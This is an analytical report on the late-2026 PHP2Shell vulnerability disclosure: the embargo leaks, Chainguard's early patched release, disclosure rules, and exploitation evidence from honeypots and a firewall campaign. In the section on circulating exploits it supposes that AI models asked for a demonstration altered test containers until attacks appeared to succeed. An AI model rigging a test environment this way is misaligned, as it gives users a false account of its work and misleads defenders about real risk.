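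The video had the worst balance of harm to benefit of everything that came out that evening. It helped defenders very little, because a recording of an attack gives an administrator nothing to install or switch off. It might have persuaded a sceptical manager that the threat was real, but watchTowr had confirmed the coming disclosure an hour and a half earlier.

Calif doesn't appear to have explained in public how the mistake happened. Half an hour after the release, it credited another researcher on X as the first to discover the vulnerability and develop an exploit. The firm had presumably prepared the video for release day. People guarding an embargoed patch can easily forget that marketing copy, slides and recordings may also reveal the vulnerability.

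### The advice for critical infrastructure

Around 23:00, critical infrastructure providers received advice on mitigations, which are blocks or settings changes that lower the risk until a fix is installed. The Foundation says this advice may also have leaked.

There was a good case for sending it. The release was still 15 hours away, the flaws were public, and a video of the attack was circulating. Operators whose failure would affect many other people needed something they could do before then.

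A mitigation also reveals something about the flaw, because an instruction to switch off a feature implies that an attack can go through it. Barnes notes, for example, that PHP's advice on Wednesday included switching off the upload-progress feature. Anyone who had seen that line on Tuesday night could have started looking for the flaw in one small part of PHP instead of the whole language. Whether Tuesday's advice included the same setting isn't public.

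*We Turned Off Your Website*, by the web agency Freelock, provides some independent evidence that advice of this kind was circulating. Freelock recalls that setting recommendations were "floating around" on Tuesday, when no fix was available. Its newsletter gives times for the American west coast, where Tuesday lasted until 07:00 UTC on Wednesday, so the recollection fits a leak at 23:00 or later. But the recommendations could equally have been guesses by people who had watched Calif's video, or general advice on making PHP safer. They didn't reassure Freelock enough to leave its clients' websites running, and it took dozens of the sites offline at around midnight.

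If the advice did leak, it's hard to say whether administrators or attackers gained more. Nothing else released that evening could be applied at once, and small hosts had no other way of getting the advice, but they couldn't tell whether it was genuine. A setting in a stranger's screenshot might be useless or might break the site, so many careful administrators would have left it alone. Attackers could test the advice on their own machines and discard it if it was false.

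When PHP suspected that the mitigations had leaked, neither publishing them to everyone nor keeping them private was clearly wrong on the evidence available that night. If they had leaked, secrecy would mostly have disadvantaged honest operators who weren't on anyone's list. But the Foundation says only that they may have leaked, and if they hadn't, publishing them would have given every attacker a clue 15 hours before most sites could update.

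### Whether the night's exploits worked

On Tuesday evening people began sharing what they said were exploits for the two flaws, often as screenshots on social media. Greig reports that several proofs of concept were circulating by then, and links to a post from 00:31 on Wednesday, more than 13 hours before the patch. It is unclear whether any of the exploits worked.

The Foundation followed several of the exploits through the evening and says the security team had found none that worked by the time of the release. Dusch later told Barnes that several of the exploits he checked worked only against a specially modified Docker container and did nothing against the default PHP image from Docker Hub.

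The difference matters because whoever builds a container can add a weakness that no ordinary server has, or remove a protection. Even a genuine screenshot of a successful attack on such a container doesn't show that the exploit would work on anyone else's website. The proper test is to run the exploit against the standard image, which anyone can download.

Dusch's comments suggest that AI contributed to these failures. He contrasted the people behind them with the researchers he works with, who use AI to improve their own work but don't leave the thinking to it. He didn't explain how the altered containers came about. Some may have been hoaxes. Others could have been honest mistakes, in which someone asked a model for a working demonstration, the model changed the test system until the attack succeeded, and the user posted the result without checking what had changed.

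Even a fake exploit could do damage, because an administrator who tried one on their own server and saw nothing happen might have concluded that the server was safe.

Dusch's finding covers only several of the exploits he had checked, not all those in circulation. The interview also appeared two days after the release, so some of the screenshots may have been taken after the patch. The Foundation had a reason to hope that none of the exploits worked, because it had defended waiting until the distributors were ready. But others could repeat Dusch's test, which makes it stronger evidence than a screenshot or an unsupported assurance.

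Neither Dusch nor the Foundation could rule out exploits that nobody had posted, because an attacker with a working exploit has good reason to keep it secret. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, mentions that Amazon later reported some exploitation from before the embargo ended. He suggests that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. This is compatible with Dusch's finding, since the public exploits could be worthless even if someone else had a working one.

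Whittaker thinks the difficulty of exploiting the bugs held most attackers back, but Lorenc stresses how little effort Chainguard needed to find the bug and build an exploit. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an exploit. Finding the faulty code or crashing a PHP worker is much easier than reliably taking over a server with standard settings. Wiz managed to do that in hours, but it already knew the bugs. A few well-equipped teams could probably have done the same overnight from the leaks, but most of the people posting screenshots weren't on those teams.

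Whittaker also concludes that the embargo "largely held", which is fair only for the fix itself. The fix stayed out of public view until Chainguard published its images, but by midnight the public had the identifiers and a recording of the attack, and possibly the mitigations as well.

Members of the disclosure group disagreed about what that night's evidence showed. Lorenc says that by Tuesday night several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that this was false, and that the reports on the group's Slack channel described only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. Both may have been referring to the same messages, because a server logs a request that resembles an attack whether or not it succeeds. Lorenc cited those reports and the amount of information already public as reasons for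 releasing Chainguard's fixed builds without waiting for PHP.

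## Chainguard's early release of patched software

Chainguard published container images with the PHP fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. PHP had announced its release for 14:00, so Chainguard was 6 hours 19 minutes ahead of the agreed time. The actual gap was 5 hours 59 minutes, because PHP released its fix at 13:40, according to a joint statement from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Most other accounts round PHP's release to 14:00.

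The same day, the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of work by everyone else in the embargo. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that reports of attacks had justified the decision.

### What Chainguard sells

Chainguard compiles open-source programs and sells them as container images with as little else in them as possible. It rebuilds the images from source every day and commits to fixing known flaws within a set time. A typical older notice, *CGA-c95g-654j-2wpp*, lists a PHP flaw from 2024 and the version of Chainguard's PHP package that fixes it. The company also offers a free starter version of its PHP image, which it advertises alongside a promise of "CVE-free" software.

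Chainguard compiles PHP itself, so it needed the fix's source code before release day, as Debian and Red Hat did. Greig quotes the Foundation's explanation that distributors got the patch early so their users could update as soon as the flaws became public.

According to Lorenc, Chainguard received the full details on Saturday 17 October, 67 days after Calif's report and five days before the original release date. It then helped test the fixes. It had kept the secret for only about four days when it published, so the length of the embargo can hardly have been its complaint.

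Chainguard sells its software largely on speed, so it had a commercial reason to release fixes first. To counter the suspicion that this was the motive, Lorenc points out that he made the fixed builds available to everyone, including people who don't pay Chainguard. His response has merit, but the free images also advertise the company.

### Lorenc's account

According to Lorenc's LinkedIn post, which Barnes reported on 22 October, one of the original researchers gave Chainguard a hint on Friday 16 October, and an AI search found the same flaw that night. Lorenc spoke to other researchers by video on Tuesday night and then decided to publish the patched builds. He says he immediately notified the disclosure group.

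In *PHP2Shell: Multiparty Disclosure, Same As It Ever Was*, Katie Moussouris (2026) writes, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Moussouris founded the company Luta Security and earlier set up Microsoft's programme for coordinating disclosures. If Lorenc's story is accurate, a researcher gave away the secret four days before petecooper's post, perhaps thinking that a friendly warning revealed nothing.

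Chainguard's own discovery raises the question of whether the embargo bound it. Someone who finds a flaw independently has made no promise of secrecy and can publish a fix. But Chainguard went looking because an insider had told it where to look, and on Wednesday it published PHP's patch, which, as Moussouris notes, it had received under embargo as a distributor. PHP's specialists took ten weeks to write that patch, so Chainguard probably couldn't have written an equivalent one over a weekend.

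Lorenc says he based the decision on how easily Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit, how much was already public, and the evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

Chainguard kept quiet on Saturday, when the flaw was just as easy to find, so the ease of discovery doesn't explain the timing by itself. On Tuesday, everyone else learned to look in PHP. Together, these two reasons make a decent case for the early release. If Chainguard could find the flaw overnight from a vague hint, a criminal group could do the same from the rumours and Calif's video, and by 07:41 the CVE identifiers had been public for nearly 17 hours.

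That argument supports an earlier release to everybody, but it doesn't show that one distributor should go first. Chainguard's repaired image did nothing for sites that got PHP elsewhere, and it revealed more to attackers than the rumours had. Chainguard was right to act alone only if attackers already knew most of what the image revealed, so the case for its decision depends mainly on the reports of exploitation.

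### Whether attacks had begun

Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member who replied to Lorenc, says he wrote the Foundation's statement. He is best known as a co-creator of Composer, the standard tool for installing PHP libraries. He insists that the reports on the group's Slack channel described only probing and attempted attacks, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time PHP released the fix.

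Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. But this treats all probing alike. Every public web server constantly receives automated requests looking for old, well-known holes, and those would prove nothing. Requests built to run PHP out of memory in the particular way these flaws required would be much more worrying, because whoever sent them would have to know roughly what the flaws were. Neither Lorenc nor Adermann has published the messages or the server logs behind them, so it isn't clear which kind of probing the vendors saw.

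They also seem to use different standards of proof. Adermann wants confirmation that an attack has succeeded. In a remark Moussouris quotes from The Register, Lorenc later described Chainguard's policy as "coordinated vulnerability disclosure, unless there's evidence of active exploits in the wild". A failed attack with a nearly finished exploit might meet Lorenc's standard but not Adermann's. The lower standard has some merit, because a victim may take days to notice a successful attack, and a warning would then come too late. But it also allows more false alarms.

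Press reports from Wednesday also blur the distinction between exploitation and attempted exploitation. In *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Krebs (2026) writes that Cloudflare had detected some exploitation, while Greig writes that it had seen attempts. According to InfoQ, Amazon later reported an exploitation attempt from four days before the patches. This report gives Lorenc's suspicion some support, but it came too late to have been a reason for it.

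Even a confirmed attack would not have settled whether Chainguard's early release was justified. Suppose that three skilled groups had a working exploit on Tuesday night. They would have learned nothing from Chainguard's images, and they would have lost a target each time a Chainguard user updated. But hundreds of less capable groups would have seen the fix for the first time. The answer depended on how many attackers already knew about the flaw, and reports from a few vendors' logs could give only a rough idea of that.

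### Who was told, and when

Lorenc says he notified the group right after deciding. Adermann says Chainguard acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". Barnes points out that these statements conflict and that neither man says exactly who heard what, or when.

Both accounts could be true. "The group" may have meant the security vendors and researchers Lorenc had just spoken to, not PHP's own developers. Or he may have posted a message that nobody on the PHP side read until the images were out. Adermann describes what was on the Slack channel in enough detail to suggest that people at PHP could read it. If Lorenc posted his notice there, one of them could have seen it, though perhaps not in the middle of the night.

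The public record does not show whether that notice was sent early enough for PHP to act on it. A warning at 03:00 UTC, for example, would have given PHP time to object, ask distributors which packages were ready, or consider releasing the source code at once, but a warning at 07:40 would have come too late to be useful.

Lorenc claims that he notified people, but not that PHP's developers agreed or that he gave them a chance to refuse. On this point, his account is compatible with Adermann's. Adermann says the embargo's participants had repeatedly reviewed it as new information came in, so Chainguard could have argued for an earlier release through that process.

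Lorenc almost certainly knew how soon PHP would release its patch. PHP had announced the new release time before midnight UTC, and by about 02:00 Redmond (2026) had passed it on to users of Laravel, a popular PHP framework, in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*. If Lorenc meant Tuesday night in American time, he was choosing between publishing immediately and waiting several hours. His case for publishing early would have been much stronger if PHP had kept to its original plan of Thursday at 15:00, because Chainguard's customers would then have had to wait more than 31 hours.

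### Who gained from the early images

The early release directly benefited people who already used Chainguard's PHP images and installed the new ones before PHP's release. Chainguard hasn't said how many did. The images came out at 09:41 in Berlin, a much better time to update than 03:41 in New York or 00:41 in California, when most American administrators were asleep. Some companies, however, have systems that install new images automatically.

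Anyone could have switched to Chainguard's free image that morning, but they would have had to know about it and then check that their site's extensions, settings and file locations still worked with a different supplier's PHP. Few people would do that to a live shop in six hours when the official fix was due at 14:00.

Other software makers waited, so their users got patched software later. Broadcom (2026), which sells hardened images in competition with Chainguard, held its patched images until PHP published the patch, then released them less than an hour later. It released its free Bitnami images that afternoon. LinuxServer.io (2026), in *PHP CVE-2026-109618/109619*, reported at noon on 22 October that it had updated all its supported images, including Nextcloud, which people use to store and share files, and phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases.

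| Who | What they could use | When (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites behind Cloudflare | Firewall rules against known attacks | 21 October, 03:02 |
| Users of Chainguard's images | Fixed images | 21 October, 07:41 |
| People who compile PHP themselves | Fixed source code | 21 October, 13:40 |
| Broadcom's paying customers | Fixed images | Within an hour of PHP's release |
| Users of LinuxServer.io's images | Fixed images | By about noon on 22 October |

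LinuxServer.io's notice gives no time zone, and some of its images may have been ready earlier. Even so, the table suggests that Chainguard's customers gained six or seven hours over Broadcom's. People relying on a maker that started work only after PHP's release waited much longer, and Chainguard had given attackers six more hours to prepare attacks on them.

Cloudflare's rules went live more than four and a half hours before Chainguard's images, going by Krebs's timing for the rules. The rules were less reliable than a fix, since an attacker might find a request that got past them. But they protected every site behind the firewall without any action by its owner. They also ran on Cloudflare's machines, so outsiders couldn't download and analyze them, and could only send requests to see which ones Cloudflare blocked. The rules therefore protected some sites that night without making the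 patch public.

Broadcom's example also weakens the case for releasing the patched software early. With a few days' preparation, an image maker could have its fix out within an hour of the official release, so Chainguard could have kept its promise of speed without breaking the embargo. But Broadcom's announcement is as much an advertisement as Chainguard's free builds were, and Broadcom had to correct it on 26 October because one of its products had taken longer to repair than it first claimed.

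### What an attacker could learn from the images

The Foundation's main complaint was that any attacker could now study the fix in compiled form while other PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard made this easier because its images contain little besides the program and it rebuilds them every day. Someone who had kept Tuesday's image could compare the PHP inside it with Wednesday's, and most of the differences would come from the security fix. Lorenc gave the images to everyone, which avoided favouring his paying customers but also gave attackers access.

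An unscheduled update can alert attackers to a vulnerability even before anyone inspects its contents. In a 2022 discussion about Linux on the oss-sec mailing list, one contributor complained that shipping a new version with a single unexplained fix amounts to shouting to attackers that the fix is important. Attackers already had reason to watch for a PHP fix, because the CVE identifiers had been public since the previous afternoon.

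Maintainers can sometimes write a patch that hides its purpose. Moussouris recalls helping Dan Kaminsky gather the companies that needed to know about a flaw he found in 2008 in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The patches took skill to interpret, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public until people had installed them. The details stayed private for 13 days after the patches shipped, until a security firm accidentally published them. PHP's flaw was much harder to hide, because the fix's central change was to remove the emergency jump at the memory limit, and Calif's video had already shown that an attack existed.

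The patch's size offered some protection, because comparing the patched and unpatched versions of PHP would have revealed many altered functions, most of them harmless. An attacker also had to build an attack that worked on a particular site, which probably only a well-equipped group could have done that morning.

The early release could have exposed site owners who updated promptly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a capable attacker needs six hours to build an exploit from the compiled fix, or four from the source code, which is easier to read. Working from Chainguard's images, the attacker is ready at 13:41. Without them, the attacker starts from the source code at 14:00 and is ready at 18:00. The early release therefore leaves an owner who updates at 15:00 exposed for 1 hour 19 minutes instead of not at all. An owner who updates on Saturday at 18:00 is exposed for about 76 hours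 instead of 72.

So the relative increase in risk was largest for people who had prepared for the announced time, as PHP asked. If an attacker needs eleven hours with the compiled program, the early images make no difference, because an attacker working from the source code would finish sooner. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes that it was "a rough sell" to claim to work on security while leaving most people exposed. He was right about the imbalance, since the images helped one company's users and could help attackers against everyone else. How much they helped attackers is unknown. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the images, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely escaped a wave of mass website hacks.

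### What the written rules allow

Lorenc says that the guidelines for coordinated disclosure allow an early release once there is evidence of exploits in the wild. Barnes reports the claim without naming the guidelines, so it's unclear which ones Lorenc meant.

PHP's own notice, published on Tuesday evening, was one possible basis for releasing early. Redmond quotes the passage in which PHP's security team reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. Those conditions are very close to Lorenc's reasons, and the team required only "evidence", not "proof". But the team reserved the right for itself, so a distributor could read the notice as a good argument to put to PHP, and hardly as permission to publish without PHP's agreement.

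The best-known rules for cases with many participants are the *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. HackerOne's collection of disclosure rules has an entry of the same title, which classes the guidelines as recommended and lists their six main practices. Responding quickly to early disclosure is one of the six and supports Lorenc's case, but others, such as keeping communications clear and consistent and minimising the exposure of everyone with a stake, do not. None of the six gives a single participant the power to end an embargo for the rest.

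FIRST's 2016 draft, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination*, already had a separate case for limited information reaching the public before a fix, which is roughly what happened on Tuesday. The 2020 edition also urges organisations to publish their policies in advance, including their thresholds for disclosure, according to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*. It would have helped PHP's developers to know beforehand that Chainguard would publish if it saw evidence of exploits. They could then have agreed with Chainguard on what counted as evidence, or sent it the patch later. It isn't public whether they knew.

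Linux distributors follow much stricter rules among themselves. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the policy of linux-distros, a private mailing list on which researchers warn distributors about flaws before publication. Members may not publish, share or even hint at what they learn there until the agreed time, unless the person who reported the flaw explicitly approves or others have already published substantially all of it. The ban also covers releasing a fix without saying what it repairs, and it has no exception for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In rare, extreme cases, a member may quietly protect its own most essential infrastructure.

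Tuesday's leaks don't seem to have met the test of substantially complete publication. The public knew the vulnerabilities' identifiers and severity, and some details from Calif's video, but didn't have the fix or a proper description of the cause.

Under Openwall's policy, a member of linux-distros that thinks a secret is already out should ask a few other members to confirm this, check that nobody objects, and then press the reporter to publish. Lorenc's video call with other researchers looks a little like the first step, but the last step is a request, and the reporter still decides.

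This policy probably didn't bind Chainguard, which isn't on the list of members. The terms it accepted from PHP aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke a written promise. linux-distros offsets its strictness by limiting embargoes to 14 days, and preferably less than seven, so members never have to keep a dangerous secret for months. PHP offered no such limit, but a 14-day limit would have made no difference to Chainguard, which had known for about four days.

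CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, warns that larger and longer embargoes are more likely to leak. Larger groups are also more likely to publish by mistake if each member can end the embargo alone, because the member quickest to believe that attacks have begun in effect decides for everyone. If each of 100 members independently has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that attacks have begun, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake is about 63%. Requiring a member to persuade two or three others first would catch many of these errors, but would cause some delay when the alarm is real.

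Leaving the decision to the maintainers also has a drawback. PHP's security team had spent two years failing to agree on a fix, and a distributor might reasonably have doubted that it would respond to a new threat overnight. But that doubt would have been a reason to call someone on the team and insist on an answer. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months earlier, advises as a general principle that details stay private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. At 07:41, almost nobody except Chainguard's users had a fixed version they could use to protect themselves.

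### What happened to Chainguard afterwards

Chainguard didn't respond when Greig asked for comment on the day of the release. In his later LinkedIn post, Lorenc praised PHP's maintainers and apologised for the extra stress his decision had caused them. He didn't apologise for the decision itself, and Moussouris wrote on 27 October that he stood by it.

He also said that Chainguard had been working through hundreds of disclosures like this one every day for three months, and called it the new normal for the industry. They can't all have been flaws this severe under an embargo this large. But if even a few were, Chainguard will face the same choice again, and it has now told maintainers what it intends to do.

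No formal penalty against Chainguard has become public. The obvious penalty would be to exclude it from the next embargo, and Broadcom quickly presented itself as the safer partner, promising never to bypass maintainers or publish uncoordinated patches. Chainguard's conduct would presumably come up if it applied to join linux-distros, since applications are debated in public and members must accept the list's policy.

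Excluding Chainguard would have drawbacks for PHP too. Chainguard's users would get their fixes later, through no fault of their own. And if the company can really find a flaw like this in one night from a passing remark, it could still find out while off the list, and it would have made no promise to stay silent.

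## Attacks before and after the patch

On Saturday 17 October 2026, three days before the first known leak, Amazon's MadPot network of honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) recorded what looks like an attack on the PHP flaws. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, disclosed the attempt in a blog post after PHP had released the fix. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that it came from an internet address tied to a commercial anonymisation network, a service that hides where its customers connect from. Moses wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had learned about the exploit before disclosure. It is also unknown whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

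### Who could have sent it

The embargo may have leaked earlier than anyone noticed. Some people had known about the vulnerabilities for more than two months by then, and their number was growing. PHP reserved the two CVE identifiers on the evening of 12 October, according to *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), the security firm GreyNoise's page tracking attacks on its decoys. Dan Lorenc says Chainguard got a friendly hint the day before the attempt. If so, there may have been other hints, and one of them could have reached an attacker.

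The sender could also have found a flaw independently. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all done so in August, and an attacker with similar AI models could have repeated their work. The timing is weak evidence against this. The embargo ran for 72 days, including the days of Calif's report and the release, and the attempt came in the last five. If an outsider had been equally likely to strike on any day, the chance of an attack falling in those five would have been about 7%. But an independent attack was more likely late in the embargo than early, because exploits take time to build and the models were improving.

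The attempt may instead have been a test by an employee of one of the dozens of security companies that were preparing protections. Testing a secret exploit on a stranger's live server would have been careless, because researchers can use their own machines and anyone reading the server's logs might obtain the exploit. The anonymisation service also fits an attacker better, although researchers use such services too.

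Finally, Amazon may have misread the request. Traffic meant to overload a server can resemble an attack on PHP's memory limit, and GreyNoise labels the two separately. But Moses's remark about how the attacker obtained exploit information suggests that Amazon saw something more specific than a crude attempt to overload a server.

Comparing the request with the exploits that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had shared under the embargo would be the best way to decide between these explanations. If the request copied an odd detail from one of them, that would suggest a leak, and a list of who had received that exploit might narrow down the source. If it reached the flaw by a route that none of the three had reported, independent discovery would be more likely. Other honeypot operators could also check their archives for the same sender, since an attacker looking for victims would probably have tried many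 addresses, while someone running a test might have tried only one. If it was a test, the person responsible could confirm that.

No one seems to have published such a comparison. Until someone does, some connection with the embargo looks slightly more likely than coincidence, but all four explanations remain possible.

### Whether AI found the flaws before attackers did

On release day, OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's discovery doesn't contradict this, because Calif first had a way to exploit the memory limit on 1 August, 77 days before the attempt on Amazon's decoys. Only an attack from July or earlier would prove OpenAI wrong, and nobody has reported one.

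The lack of reports is weak evidence that there were no attacks, because the faulty code had been in PHP since at least 2012 and defenders didn't know what to look for until the autumn of 2026. Someone with a secret way into web servers would have had good reason to use it only on a few chosen targets, where no honeypot would record it. A failed attack might have left only a crashed PHP worker, which few administrators would investigate. OpenAI's qualification, "to its knowledge", therefore matters.

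The PHP Foundation acknowledges that PHP's own developers noticed the memory-limit problem in 2024, so the claim that AI found the flaws is only partly true. As far as anyone knows, researchers using AI models were the first to find a way to exploit that problem.

Finding the flaws first also gave site owners limited protection, because they benefit from an early discovery only if they get the fix before they are attacked. If the request of 17 October was a real attack, the researchers lost their lead over attackers four days before the patch.

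### Attempts between the leak and the release

More attempts followed once the flaws' identifiers were public. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security firm OffSeq, dates the first exploit-like request received by the firm's decoys to 21:57 UTC on 20 October. That was about seven hours after the identifiers began to circulate and two hours after Calif accidentally published its video. The decoys imitate a server only superficially, so they couldn't show whether the request would have worked.

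Amazon's honeypots received more probes in the hours before the release. Riley writes that Amazon suspected more than one attacker because the probes varied in content and came through different anonymised connections. Nobody knows whether any of them would have succeeded, which fits the Foundation's finding that none of the public exploits it had seen by then worked.

GreyNoise's count starts on 21 October, and the earliest related activity it recorded was at 08:36 that morning, about five hours before the release. The sender's software identified itself as a PHP2Shell scanner and included the number of the memory-limit flaw. An attacker trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to do that, so the sender may have been a researcher or a curious amateur.

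The scan came 55 minutes after Chainguard published its repaired images, but the timing doesn't show that the two were connected. The sender needed only the CVE identifier to label the tool, and the identifier had been public since the previous afternoon.

### How the release changed the number of attempts

Cloudflare filters traffic for very many websites, so it could see much more of the activity than a honeypot operator. Riley reports rough totals that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave on X. The post's ID shows that he posted them at 01:25 UTC on 22 October, nearly 12 hours after the release.

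| Period | Attempts Cloudflare saw | Implied hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 hours before disclosure | Thousands | Under 1,000 |
| The first 45 minutes after it | Tens of thousands | At least 13,300 |
| The first two hours after it | Hundreds of thousands | At least 50,000 |
| Up to Prince's post | Millions | At least 80,000 |

The rates in the table are cautious because they use the highest possible figure before disclosure and the lowest possible figure after it. "Thousands" of attempts over 10 hours means fewer than 10,000, or under 1,000 an hour. "Tens of thousands" in three-quarters of an hour means at least 10,000, or at least 13,300 an hour. The rate therefore rose at least thirteenfold as soon as the flaws were public, and probably by much more.

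The count before disclosure may be incomplete. Cloudflare's firewall rules for the flaws went live only about ten and a half hours before the release, which is close to the period Prince described. If Cloudflare recognised attempts only with those rules, it would have missed any made on the evening of the leak. But it probably didn't miss enough to change the overall picture, because OffSeq and Amazon recorded so little that evening.

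The patch's release set off far more attacks than the leak did. This isn't surprising, because the release gave everyone the source code of the fix, and Riley reports that new proofs of concept appeared within hours. People used them against Amazon's sensors almost immediately. Some of the traffic was presumably harmless, since researchers and site owners also test servers when a serious flaw becomes public.

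The number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one machine can try thousands of websites. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 239,439 sessions from 414 internet addresses, or about 580 per address. At that rate, about 1,700 addresses could produce a million attempts. Interest was also fading by then. GreyNoise had seen only three new addresses in the previous 12 hours, compared with an average of nearly 30 per 12-hour period since its first sighting.

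### Probing, attempts, working exploits and break-ins

In the first days after the release, security companies and governments seemed to disagree about whether attackers were exploiting PHP2Shell. Distinguishing four grades of evidence resolves much of the disagreement.

| Grade | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Probing | Someone checked whether a server might have the flaw |
| Attempt | Someone sent a request meant to exploit the flaw, whatever the result |
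| Working exploit | An exploit took control of an unmodified vulnerable system, which may be a decoy |
| Confirmed break-in | An attacker got into a system that somebody actually used |

Amazon described the flaws as "being broadly exploited in the wild". On 22 October Defiant, the company behind the WordPress security tool Wordfence, said that it had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes but had not confirmed any compromises among the more than 5 million sites it protects. The two statements can both be true, because Amazon's evidence consisted of attempts recorded by honeypots.

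Others also found no successful attacks at first. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none of the attempts had worked yet, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The security firms Huntress and watchTowr and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no confirmed compromises to report either.

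Wordfence's figures may not include every successful attack. The tool runs inside PHP as part of a WordPress site, but the most dangerous version of the attack worked before any of the site's own code had run, so Wordfence could have missed it as it happened. It might still have found files that an intruder left behind, but someone who only stole passwords from memory may have left none.

CISA changed its position on 26 October, when it added both flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 29 October to install the patches. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) treats the listing as confirmation of exploitation, but adds that the number of successful attacks was unclear and that researchers had not seen the mass exploitation many had feared. A listing doesn't by itself establish a break-in, because CISA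 has traditionally counted attempts too, including those against honeypots.

GreyNoise recorded its first working exploit two days later, nearly a week after the release. At 05:14 UTC on 28 October, an attacker took control of one of its deliberately vulnerable decoys and ran commands on it. The same address succeeded again an hour and a half later. GreyNoise had logged 209,276 attempts by that evening, but these figures don't give a meaningful success rate because many of the attempts may have gone to decoys without the flaw.

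By the next day GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). GreyNoise counts an exploitation as successful when an attacker runs commands on one of its own vulnerable sensors, so all six presumably hit decoys rather than real victims.

### The attacks on firewalls

The best-documented break-ins involved firewalls, not websites. On 25 October the cybersecurity company Dream found target lists, scripts and attack logs from what appeared to be a Chinese hacking campaign. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes how the attackers took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. PHP2Shell gave them only limited access, so they combined it with Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May.

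According to Greig, the attackers began with about 19,000 firewalls that were reachable from the internet and narrowed these down to about 5,000. They then kept only the 240 in the four countries that ran software versions for which they had prepared the exploit, and broke into about one in ten of them. In most cases they only installed a backdoor. But at a US government-affiliated organisation, Dream says, they extracted account credentials and a list of the users on its internal network.

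Greig reports 24 compromised firewalls, while Dream's own report and Zorz (2026), in *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*, give 25. The difference may come from the government-affiliated servers. Greig reports that the attackers did nothing further on 22 of the firewalls and pursued two, but Dream writes that they concentrated on three government-affiliated servers. Adding those three to Greig's 22 would give 25.

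Dream didn't name the maker of the firewalls. Arghire (2026) identifies it as Palo Alto Networks in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. Fadilpašić (2026) writes more cautiously in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* that Palo Alto firewalls with outdated software seem to have been the target.

The evidence for these break-ins is good but comes mostly from one source. Kfir Fleischer, who leads Dream's cyber research, told Greig that the attackers' logs recorded successful exploitation and a check that they had gained full control. Attackers have little reason to exaggerate in their own working files. Dream is less sure how far the attackers got afterwards, and begins one passage about the consequences with "If any of these attacks worked". Dream also has a commercial interest in the story because it credits the discovery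 to its own AI research product.

On 28 October CISA added Fragnesia to its catalogue, and Zorz quotes its warning that attackers can combine that flaw with PHP2Shell to install hidden access and run commands with full control. The warning matches what Dream had described two days earlier, which gives Dream's account some official support. But CISA declined to comment on Dream's report, so it isn't clear whether the agency had its own evidence.

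The attackers succeeded against firewalls, while many attempts on websites failed, because firewalls vary less. Greig reports that dozens of experts said most attacks on these flaws would require an exploit made for the particular target. Websites differ in their PHP version, extensions and settings, so an exploit that works on one may only crash another. Firewalls of the same model and software version are nearly identical, so an attacker can develop an exploit on one and use it on many. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo warned that attackers could do the same with other kinds of devices that contain PHP.

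### How many break-ins are confirmed

The firewalls, 24 or 25 devices from a single campaign, are the only sizeable group of victims for which detailed evidence is public. That evidence comes from a security company's investigation, not from statements by the owners. Arghire reported on 30 October that no WordPress site had been compromised, although more than 22.6 million internet-facing systems were potentially vulnerable.

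There may have been at least one more victim. The summary of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) says that attackers obtained password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and login secrets from a European government body, but the headline mentions only attempts. It is safer to leave this case out of the count until the victim or an investigator confirms that the attack succeeded.

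No newly confirmed PHP2Shell break-in seems to have become public in November, when the news was about other PHP flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that one of them became public on 23 October, two days after the PHP2Shell patches, but that PHP announced a fix only on 19 November. News of another, phpAfterShell, came four days after that announcement. Arghire (2026) presents it in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* as a way to revive the earlier attack. These flaws make later break-ins harder to classify, because an attacker could have used one of them to enter a server that already had the October patch.

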